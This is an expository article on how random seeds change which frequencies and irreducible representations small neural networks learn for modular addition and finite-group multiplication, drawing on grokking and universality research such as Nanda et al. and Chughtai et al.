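# How Random Seeds Change the Frequencies and Group Representations That Networks Learn

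## Modular addition, finite groups and what a random seed sets

Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 20 is 7. Small neural networks can learn it perfectly, and since about 2022 researchers have used it, along with the more general operation of multiplication in finite groups, to study what networks learn in training. These tasks are useful because the mathematics behind them is complete. Every finite group has a finite list of building blocks (waves for modular addition, matrices in general), so researchers can check which ones a trained network uses. Two networks that differ only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates a training run's random draws, often reach the same near-perfect accuracy using different building blocks.

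That matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights what the network computes. Much of this work analyzes a single network. Whether the results apply to another depends on whether training is "universal" in a strong sense, where similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, or only in a weak sense, where they share principles but differ in the particulars.

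### The task and the two networks

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in an operation table, in which the cell in row a and column b holds the result of combining a with b. They trained each network on some of the cells and tested it on the rest. Each element enters as a separate symbol, in practice a "one-hot" vector, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that element. Nothing in this input indicates that 5 comes after 4, so the network can learn such facts only from the results in the training cells. As Power and colleagues point out, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task for a network, because a suitable renaming of the symbols turns one table into the other.

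Most of the reverse-engineering work uses one of two architectures. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The transformer reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), turns each into a vector of 128 numbers called its embedding, mixes the vectors with four attention heads, passes the result through 512 hidden neurons and outputs 113 logits, one score per possible answer. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) also used that transformer, but they most closely studied a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer and no attention. The MLP gives each input its own embedding of 256 numbers, joins the two embeddings end to end and feeds them to 128 neurons. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, and a final matrix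 turns the neurons' outputs into logits.

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network on 40% of the multiplication table, or 5,760 of the 14,400 products for a group of 120 elements. Both teams used full-batch training, where every update uses the whole training set, and weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

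Networks trained on these tasks often fit the training data long before they generalise, a delay that Power and colleagues named "grokking". In their most extreme example, division modulo 97 with half the table for training, accuracy on the training cells was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the held-out cells took close to a million steps to reach that level. The delay depends on scarce training data. Nanda and colleagues saw it with 30% to 50% of the pairs but not with 60% or more, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) deliberately uses only 20% to produce it. Researchers are still proposing explanations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay prunes leftover noise and sharpens the learned waves. *Misalignment of Low-Loss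 Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) proposes a different cause. The delay probably matters little for the variation between seeds, since He and colleagues find the same kind of wave in networks trained on the full table, which leaves no held-out cells.

### Groups

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to p − 1 under addition modulo p form the cyclic group C_p, whose identity is 0. A group's rule is generally called multiplication, so the task Nanda and colleagues studied is multiplication in C_113.

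The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form the symmetric group S_5, where combining two elements means carrying out one rearrangement after the other. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB. Because order matters, the MLP has separate embeddings for its left and right inputs. S_5 is the main test case for Chughtai and colleagues, and also for Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), who repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and interpreted the mechanism differently.

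### From frequencies to irreducible representations

We can space the numbers modulo p evenly around a circle, with x at the angle 2πx/p, so that adding b means turning by b steps. We can also change the step size by choosing any whole number k and putting x at the angle 2πkx/p, so that each increase of x by 1 adds 2πk/p to the angle. With p = 113, a step is 3.2 degrees when k = 1 and 44.6 degrees when k = 14. For every k, the angle for a plus the angle for b equals the angle for a + b, up to whole turns, so the angles can be used for addition.

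The number k is the frequency, and the pointer's two coordinates are the waves cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p). Frequencies k and p − k turn the pointer by the same amount in opposite directions, so their waves are the same except that the sine changes sign. For an odd prime p, the distinct frequencies therefore run from 1 to (p − 1)/2, and C_113 has 56.

As a matrix, the rotation that belongs to x is

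$$\rho_k(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi kx}{p} & -\sin\frac{2\pi kx}{p}\\[4pt] \sin\frac{2\pi kx}{p} & \cos\frac{2\pi kx}{p}\end{pmatrix}$$

and the rule for angles becomes $\rho_k(a)\rho_k(b)=\rho_k(a+b)$. Multiplying the matrices does the addition. This property makes sense for any group: a representation assigns to each element g an invertible square matrix ρ(g) in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab) for every pair.

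Some representations can be split into smaller ones. For example, S_5 can be represented by the 5×5 matrices that permute five coordinates. Each of these matrices leaves any vector with five equal entries unchanged, so a single change of coordinates splits them all into a 1×1 block, which is always 1, and a 4×4 block. Neither block can be split further. Representations that can't be split are called irreducible representations, or "irreps". By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group splits into irreps.

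S_5 has seven irreps:

- the trivial irrep, the 1×1 block that is always 1 and so cannot tell any two elements apart;
- the sign irrep, also of dimension 1, which is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number;
- the standard irrep, the 4×4 block above;
- the standard irrep times the sign, again of dimension 4;
- two irreps of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6.

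The squares of the dimensions, 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36, add up to 120, the number of elements in the group. This rule holds for every finite group, provided the matrices may have complex entries. With complex entries, C_113 has 113 irreps of dimension 1. If the entries must be real, irreps k and 113 − k combine into one, which gives the 56 rotation matrices plus the trivial irrep, and the rule about squares no longer holds. Each rotation matrix has four entries but only two independent waves, so counting two for each rotation matrix and one for the trivial irrep gives 56 × 2 + 1 = 113.

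The character of an irrep is the trace of its matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. For frequency k it is 2cos(2πkx/p). A character is largest at the identity, where it equals the irrep's dimension. For the standard irrep of S_5, it is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one, so it is 4 for the identity and 2 for a single swap. The peak at the identity is useful because the element abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c is the right answer ab. The peak is less sharp for some irreps. The sign character, for example, takes its maximum of 1 on all 60 even permutations, so it cannot single out one answer by itself.

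### What a seed fixes and what it leaves alone

A training run uses random numbers in a few places, and the seed makes them repeatable. The seed sets the initial weights and, in many studies, which cells of the table go into the training set. Stander and colleagues, for example, drew a new 40% sample for each of their 128 runs on S_5. The seed can also set the order of examples when training uses small batches, and which neurons are switched off when it uses dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). Full-batch training without dropout has neither of these sources of randomness. The seed does not change the group, the architecture, the size of the training set, the learning rate, the weight decay or the number of steps.

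When one seed controls both the weights and the split, a difference between two runs could come from either. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) fixes the split with a seed of 0 and uses each run's seed only for the initial weights. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reuses the same 1,882 training pairs in all its experiments. He and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by training on every pair modulo 23, which leaves no split to vary. On the related task of predicting pseudo-random numbers, *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) compares two sets of three models. Models in the first set share a dataset but have different seeds for weights and batch order, while those in the second are trained on different datasets.

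Chughtai and colleagues report that the choice of irreps varies "even when the training data and architecture are identical", so the initial weights are the most likely source of the variation in full-batch training, though they may not be the only one. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) treats the numerical environment, the conditions under which the machine carries out its arithmetic, as a second variable that interacts with the seed. It also warns that claims about grokking from a single seed can mislead.

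### Reading off what a network has learned

An analyst finds the frequencies or irreps in a network with a Fourier transform. One row of an embedding matrix holds one number for each group element, so it is a function f on the group. On a cyclic group of n elements the discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each wave f contains:

$$\hat f(k)=\sum_{x=0}^{n-1} f(x)\,e^{-2\pi i kx/n}$$

For any other finite group the irrep's matrix takes the place of the wave:

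$$\hat f(\rho)=\sum_{g} f(g)\,\rho(g)$$

Stander and colleagues apply this second formula wherever a matrix of weights or activations has one entry per group element. Chughtai and colleagues use an equivalent method, writing each entry of an irrep's matrices as a vector over the group and computing what share of the embedding lies in the span of these vectors. The spans for different irreps are orthogonal and together make up the full space of vectors over the group, so the shares add up to 100%.

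Before training, random weights give each irrep of S_5 a share of about d²/120, where d is its dimension. That is under 1% for the sign irrep, 13% for the standard irrep and 30% for the six-dimensional one. In the trained MLP that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign irrep had 7% of each embedding, the standard irrep had 93%, and the others had no measurable share. The same method, a Fourier transform of the weights, also works on single neurons. In a network for addition modulo 23, He and colleagues applied it to each of 512 neurons and found one dominant frequency per neuron.

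A frequency can have power in the weights without the network making much use of it. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' main transformer had noticeable power at six of the 56 frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). To test each frequency, Nanda and colleagues transformed the logits over all pairs of inputs, set that frequency's components to zero and recomputed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing any one of the five raised the loss sharply, and removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Frequencies whose removal sharply raises the loss are the network's key frequencies.

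*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) studies addition modulo 31, which has only 15 frequencies. It ranks the frequencies by their power in the first layer and compares the top ones with randomly drawn ones as a control. Keeping the top frequencies preserved more test accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing them reduced accuracy more. This held in every seed and for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14.

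The transform shows which irreps a network's weights contain, but not how the network computes with them, which is harder to determine. Stander and colleagues saw the same concentration on irreps in their S_5 networks and attribute it to neurons that respond to cosets, the shifted copies of a subgroup that divide the group into equal parts.

Nanda and colleagues also trained their transformer from four more seeds. The key frequencies in these runs were, in order: 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51. Including the main run, the five networks used 17 different frequencies, none of which appeared in more than two networks. All four additional networks responded to the removal of frequencies in the same way as the first. Removing the key frequencies raised each network's loss to at least 6.5, worse than the 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability,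 while removing all the other frequencies improved its performance.

The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier work as finding three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers but every available frequency in one-layer MLPs, in which case the seed would not affect which frequencies an MLP learns. All five transformers use waves, but the particular frequencies and their number change with the seed. Five runs on one group cannot show which results recur in other groups and networks, or what in the initial weights leads a run to learn frequency 14 instead of 40.

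## How a few frequencies solve modular addition, and why no single one is favoured

The five transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 share few key frequencies, but they all add in the same way. This method works with any frequency, so changing the seed can change the frequencies without changing the answers. But with a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers, and all five networks combine several frequencies.

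### Adding with waves

Take one frequency k and write w = 2πk/p for the angle of a single step. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. The embedding replaces the symbols a and b with the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network multiplies these waves together and combines the products into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The first, for example, is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
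3. The output matrix holds cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c. Multiplying by it gives cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

The final wave reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this for each key frequency and adds up the results, so that

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

where K is the set of key frequencies and the α's are positive weights. Apart from a factor of 2, each cosine is the character of abc⁻¹ for one irrep of the cyclic group, and Chughtai and colleagues used this fact to extend the algorithm to other groups.

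Looking up waves and applying an output matrix are easy for a network. Multiplying two waves is harder, because a layer mostly adds up weighted inputs. In the main transformer, attention does part of the work. The share of attention that a head gives to a rather than b is about one half, plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. The head multiplies this share by what it reads from the embeddings, which are also waves. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that form products in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two heads have almost opposite attention patterns, and together they amplify all five frequencies. The hidden neurons do the rest. (Some transformers form the products differently, in a variant that researchers call the "pizza" algorithm.)

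An MLP has no attention, so its neurons have to do all the multiplying. This is easiest to see if each neuron squares its input instead of replacing negative values with zero, a simplification that He and colleagues use in their theory. Suppose a neuron with phase φ receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ). The square contains 2cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ), which equals cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b)). The first of these terms depends on the sum a + b, as required, but at twice the phase. He and colleagues found that the output weights of trained neurons have this doubled phase. They also found that the phases of neurons with the same frequency lie almost evenly around the circle, which makes most of the unwanted terms cancel. For squaring neurons with perfectly even phases, a short calculation shows that the total is proportional to

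$$\left[1+\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The factor in brackets is never negative, so the frequency always favours the right answer. But the factor is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite each other on that frequency's circle, and the network needs other frequencies for those pairs.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

Nanda and colleagues checked the formula against the main transformer's weights and outputs. The matrix that maps its hidden neurons to its logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Projecting the neurons' activations onto these directions gives approximately the waves cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explain 93% to 98% of the variance.

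The formula, with five fitted weights, explains 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits (one for each combination of a, b and c). The other 5% seems to be noise, because replacing the real logits with the formula reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The four runs with other seeds passed the same tests, although the relative strengths of the frequencies differed. In the run with frequencies 40, 44 and 53, the waves at 44 were more than three times as strong as those at 40. In the main run, the strongest frequency was about 1.6 times as strong as the weakest.

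Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the number of layers, the modulus and the type of regularisation. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. Five runs modulo 109 gave five different sets of frequencies, such as 6, 7, 22 and 25 in one run and 13, 23, 39 and 45 in another. One run on 80% of the pairs ended with only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, but the formula explained only 64% of the variance in that run. Some runs with dropout had eight or nine key frequencies.

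The fit is looser in the MLPs with two hidden layers in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. After ordinary training on addition modulo 31, cosines of a + b − c explain only 57% of the variance in the logits. Still, a sum of cosines fitted to the training pairs alone gives the right answer for every held-out pair in every seed. The part that the cosines miss correlates at only 0.235 between networks with different initial weights, so it doesn't look like a second algorithm.

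Cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all possible answers. If the formula held perfectly, two networks with no key frequency in common would therefore have uncorrelated logits, even though they would give the same top answer to every sum. This makes a low correlation between outputs weak evidence that two networks use different methods. Modulo 31, some overlap in frequencies is hard to avoid, because a network needs about seven of the 15 to keep 95% of its accuracy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a correlation of 0.446 between the logits of different seeds trained on the same data.

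### Why one frequency leaves near-ties

For a prime modulus p, one frequency is enough in principle. A frequency k puts the p possible answers at p different points on the circle, and only the right answer has a cosine of exactly 1. But the two nearest wrong answers are only 1/p of a turn away, whatever the frequency. For p = 113 and a weight of 1, the gap between the right answer's logit and theirs is therefore 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015.

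Frequencies differ in which wrong answers are the neighbours. For frequency 14 they are the answers that are off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn. Nanda and colleagues use this case to explain why networks combine frequencies. At an offset of 8, frequency 14 gives 0.998 and frequency 35 gives −0.990, so adding them removes the near-tie. An offset of 16 is still a problem, since the two frequencies give 0.994 and 0.961, but there frequency 52 gives −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56, apparently a slip.)

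When all five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, score 2.59. The gap of 2.41 is more than 1,500 times the gap for one frequency.

These gaps matter because the network turns logits into probabilities by taking exponentials, so a gap of g makes the right answer e^g times as probable as the runner-up. For a ratio of 1,000, a network with a single frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 4,500, while a network with the five key frequencies needs a weight of only about 2.9 on each. Weight decay should therefore strongly favour the combination.

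How many frequencies are enough? *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* answers this with an approximate calculation. It treats the m key frequencies as random draws with equal weights, so that the right answer scores m. Every wrong answer then trails by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

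where n is the modulus. If ρ is one half and δ is about 0.16, the right-hand side is simply ln n, which is 4.7 for n = 113. This is close to the three to five frequencies in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, although the exact match depends on the choice of δ and ρ. The growth with n is a better test. In MLPs with trained embeddings, on moduli up to 4,999, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. Solutions with a single frequency also turned up, but rarely, and only at the edge of the range of training settings.

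### An example with eleven numbers

Addition modulo 11 has only five frequencies, so we can write out all the scores. The table gives the equally weighted sum of cosines for an answer that is off by a given amount in either direction.

| Answer off by | {1} | {1, 3} | {2, 5} | {1, 2} | all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.699 | −0.544 | 1.257 | −0.5 |
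| 2 | 0.415 | −0.544 | 0.186 | −0.239 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.142 | 0.273 | −1.614 | −1.102 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.655 | 0.186 | 0.273 | −0.797 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.959 | −1.614 | 0.699 | −0.118 | −0.5 |
| **Logit gap** | **0.159** | **1.30** | **1.30** | **0.74** | **5.5** |

Adding a second frequency increases the gap a lot, but how much depends on the pair. Frequencies 1 and 3 give a larger gap than frequencies 1 and 2, because an answer that is off by 1 gets a fairly high score from both 1 and 2 but a negative score from 3. With all five frequencies, every wrong answer has the same score and the gap is largest, even relative to the total weight.

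The columns for {1, 3} and {2, 5} contain the same numbers in a different order. Doubling every number modulo 11 turns frequencies 1 and 3 into 2 and 6, and 6 is the same frequency as 5 because 5 + 6 = 11. The doubling only rearranges the wrong answers, so the gap can't change, but different wrong answers come second. For 7 + 8, where the right answer is 4, the runners-up are 3 and 5 with the pair {1, 3}, and 9 and 10 with the pair {2, 5}.

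Multiplying by other numbers gives the remaining pairs. The ten possible pairs fall into two classes of five:

- {1, 3}, {2, 5}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} and {4, 5}, all with a gap of 1.30;
- {1, 2}, {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {1, 5}, all with a gap of 0.74. In each of these, one frequency is double the other, modulo 11 and counting k and 11 − k as the same.

No multiplication turns a pair in one class into a pair in the other.

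### Why every frequency has the same chance

The same trick works for any prime p. We choose a number m from 1 to p − 1 and rename every number x as mx modulo p. No two numbers get the same new name, and every correct sum stays correct because m(a + b) = ma + mb. Modulo 11 with m = 2, for instance, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 3. This renaming is an automorphism of the group, and it multiplies every frequency by the same factor. We can turn any frequency into any other by choosing the right m. Modulo 113, multiplying by 59 turns frequency 14 into 35.

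*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* uses this renaming to convert neurons of different frequencies to frequency 1, after which their activations look alike. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) likewise describes the frequencies as equivalent circles with different step sizes. The link to random seeds is derived from this equivalence and is not a result from either paper.

Suppose we rename the numbers throughout a training run, in the inputs, the answers and the choice of training pairs. With one-hot inputs, this only changes which weights belong to which number, so training proceeds as before with the weights rearranged. The run ends with the original key frequencies, all multiplied by a common factor. If the initial weights for every number are independent draws from the same distribution, the rearranged starting point is as probable as the original. The same is true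 of the training pairs if they are a uniformly random sample or the whole table. Over many seeds, a set of key frequencies and any multiple of it must therefore occur equally often.

Each frequency is therefore equally likely to be a key frequency across random seeds. Within one run, the initial weights can still favour particular frequencies, as *Survival of the Fittest Representation* finds.

The five transformers of Nanda and colleagues fit this prediction, although five runs are a weak test. They have 20 key frequencies in total, 17 of them distinct. If each run had drawn its key frequencies uniformly at random from the 56 available, we would expect about 17.4 distinct ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* provides much stronger evidence. Across 100,000 seeds, MLPs trained on addition modulo the prime 89 learned all the frequencies about equally often.

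*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies a generalised form of modular addition in which a frequency can be a tuple of whole numbers. Within a single run of a wide network, each neuron ends up with one frequency, and every frequency gets nearly the same number of neurons.

Modulo 11, the symmetry makes the set of frequencies {1, 3} exactly as likely as {2, 5}, but it doesn't determine how likely {1, 3} is compared with {1, 2}. Some combinations do seem to be more common than others in trained networks. In the 100,000 runs modulo 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have also learned 1 or 4, which are half and double 2. The weaker class of pairs modulo 11 has the same relation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* attributes this to such frequencies raising the logits of the same wrong answers, as {1, 2}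 does in the table.

Renaming the frequencies also doesn't fully explain the differences between seeds. Under renaming by multiplication modulo 113, the 367,290 possible sets of four frequencies fall into 6,566 classes. Three of the five transformers have four key frequencies each, and no multiplication turns any of these three sets into another.

The argument holds only if training treats all the numbers alike. It would fail, for example, if the network received the numbers as digits, or if the examples always came in an order that depends on their values. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) tested the effect of order on modular arithmetic with p = 9,973, training on 0.3% of the possible pairs. Test accuracy reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 epochs (passes through the training data) with either of two fixed orders, but was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs with random reshuffling. The structure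 of the order determined the network's fundamental frequency, which was the same in every seed tested, whatever the initial weights or the choice of training pairs.

### Composite moduli

If the modulus n isn't prime, multiplying by a number is a valid renaming only if that number has no common factor with n. Such a multiplication doesn't change the greatest common divisor of a frequency and n, so the frequencies fall into classes, one for each common divisor. The symmetry guarantees equal chances only within a class. For n = 91, which is 7 × 13, the classes are the 36 frequencies that have no common factor with 91, the six multiples of 7, and the three multiples of 13.

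The classes also differ in whether one frequency can identify the answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues point out that a representation singles out one answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it assigns a different matrix to every element. Modulo 91, frequency 7 is not faithful. It repeats every 13 numbers, so it gives the same score to seven answers and determines the answer only modulo 13. Frequency 13 determines it only modulo 7, but the two together determine it completely, by the Chinese remainder theorem. With equal weights, their logit gap is 0.115, almost 50 times the gap for a single faithful frequency.

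*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found that networks often learned just one frequency that shares a factor with the modulus, alongside others that share none, rather than the exact decomposition it initially expected. Across 100,000 seeds modulo 91, all 45 frequencies were about equally common, although the symmetry requires this only within each class. In the paper's 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, however, every architecture favoured frequencies that divide the numbers into exact cosets. Frequencies 11, 22 and 33 are each alone in their class there, so the symmetry doesn't constrain how often networks learn them. Networks that learned 22 or 33 also used far fewer neurons for that frequency than for others.

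## The 2023 universality study of group multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues tested on seven groups whether networks always learn the simplest irreps that solve the task, and found that the choice of irreps changed from seed to seed. The question doesn't arise for addition modulo a prime, where renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so the task favours none of them. In most other groups, the irreps differ in ways that renaming the elements can't remove. Those of S_5, for example, have between one and six dimensions.

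### The universality hypothesis before 2023

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. All four had validation accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose responses to the images correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features formed in both networks while others had no counterpart.

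In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized this into the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had found neurons that detect curves in several image models with different architectures, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They also warned that correlations can mislead, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs.

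Whether universality holds affects how researchers spend their time. Olah and colleagues suggested that if it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applied across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each one separately. Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where only some lessons carry over from model to model.

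Group multiplication made the hypothesis easier to test because Chughtai and colleagues could check each network against the group's full list of irreps, rather than decide whether two loosely similar neurons detect the same thing.

### An algorithm for any finite group

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose works with any irrep ρ, apart from the trivial one, and has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
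2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score every possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This is the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), or in other words the character of abc⁻¹.

The right answer gets the highest score because the character, which is the trace of an element's matrix, is largest at the identity. Multiplying an element of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so some power of its matrix is the identity matrix, and all the matrix's eigenvalues must lie on the unit circle. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so for a d-dimensional irrep with real entries it can't exceed d, and it equals d only if the matrix is the identity matrix. With a faithful irrep, only the right answer reaches this maximum.

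Modular addition is the special case where the group is cyclic. The matrices are then rotations, and their traces are twice the cosines that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer's logits.

As in modular addition, the multiplication in step 2 is the hard part for a network. Step 3 is easy because the trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), and the output matrix can store the weights, which are the entries of ρ(c⁻¹). A network can also add up the scores from several irreps, as the transformers combined several frequencies.

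### Evidence from one S_5 network

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a single MLP, which Chughtai and colleagues trained on S_5 for 250,000 epochs. They compared its 1.7 million logits with the characters of the six non-trivial irreps. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the other four. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations can be added, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this two-character approximation reduced the test loss by 70%.

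The weights are just as concentrated. The output matrix could have rank 120, but 94% of it lies in 17 directions, 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4×4 matrices and one for the sign irrep. Of the 128 neurons, 119 respond only to the standard irrep, seven respond only to the sign irrep, and two never activate.

Chughtai and colleagues removed these components from the neurons' activations one at a time to find out which ones the network needs. Removing the directions for ρ(ab) in the standard irrep raised the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing ρ(ab) in the sign irrep raised it only to 0.0009. The loss didn't change when they removed the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b), which steps 1 and 2 need but step 3 doesn't.

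The characters show why the sign irrep helps even though it can't identify any answer by itself. The table sorts the 120 possible answers by the permutation abc⁻¹, which measures how far c is from the right answer. The last column weights the sign character 0.66 times as much as the standard character, the ratio of their correlations with the network's logits.

| abc⁻¹ | Answers | Standard | Sign | Standard + 0.66 × sign |
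|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (right answer) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.66 |
| one swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1.34 |
| cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.66 |
| two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.66 |
| cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −0.66 |
| cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | −0.34 |
| swap and cycle of three | 20 | −1 | −1 | −1.66 |

With the standard irrep alone, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the ten that are one swap away from the correct answer, and their logits are 2 below its logit. The sign irrep lowers the logits of these ten answers, which widens the gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer to 3. Because probabilities depend exponentially on this gap, the loss becomes much smaller.

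The main network is an unusually good fit, however. Its key characters explain 84.8% of the logit variance, the highest share among the 40 runs on non-cyclic groups in the full results. The shares for the other 39 runs range from 25% to 73%, including 59% for an S_5 network with the same two key irreps as the main network. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to the neurons' imperfect multiplication, which leaves traces of ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the logits.

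### The unexplained multiplication

How do neurons that only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero (an operation called ReLU) multiply two matrices? For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues answer this completely. Its "matrices" are single numbers, +1 or −1. If we write s and t for the signs of a and b, four neurons are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)=2st$$

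The paper prints the sum with four plus signs, apparently by mistake, since its description of the output weights gives the signs used here. The seven sign neurons in the main network have exactly these forms, with some duplicates.

Chughtai and colleagues have no such account for the standard irrep. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices entry by entry takes 64 products, which would need 256 neurons at four per product, but the network has only 128. They guess that networks use a more efficient scheme, such as Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices with fewer products, but they don't identify one.

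The activations don't settle the question either. In the standard neurons, ρ(a) accounts for 39.6% of the variance, ρ(b) for 37.1% and ρ(ab) for only 11.3%. The other 12% fits none of them. The low share for ρ(ab) is not by itself strong evidence against multiplication, because a single ReLU neuron always produces by-products. In the sign neurons, where the multiplication is exact, ReLU(s + t) equals (1 + s + t + st)/2, so the product st accounts for only a third of the variance. However, we can see how the by-products cancel for the sign irrep, but not for the standard irrep.

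Two other results are weaker evidence of matrix multiplication than they seem. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard irrep's matrices from the neurons with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, but only after projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab). Almost any sufficiently varied activations would then yield the same matrices. The ablations have a similar limitation. Logits are weighted sums of the neurons' outputs, so if the logits contain the character of abc⁻¹, the neurons must contain ρ(ab), however the network computed it. Stander and colleagues later proposed that networks compute it using cosets, without multiplying matrices.

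### Fifty seeds on S_5

To test the effect of the seed, Chughtai and colleagues trained the same MLP on S_5 from 50 different seeds. The networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned the two five-dimensional irreps and the product of the standard and sign irreps less often, all three at about the same rate. None of the 50 learned the six-dimensional irrep. Networks most commonly had two key irreps, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

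Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn only the smallest faithful irreps of S_5, which are the two four-dimensional ones, either picking one arbitrarily or learning both. Instead, networks commonly learned five-dimensional irreps. They also learned the standard irrep more often than the standard irrep times the sign, even though the two have the same dimension and, according to Chughtai and colleagues, the signed version performs better for the same total size of weights. Used alone, the signed version has a logit gap of 3 instead of 2. Smaller irreps tended to be more common and the largest never appeared, but dimension predicts only this rough trend. Chughtai and colleagues add that larger irreps may also perform better for a given size of weights, which makes it unclear which irreps are the simplest for a network.

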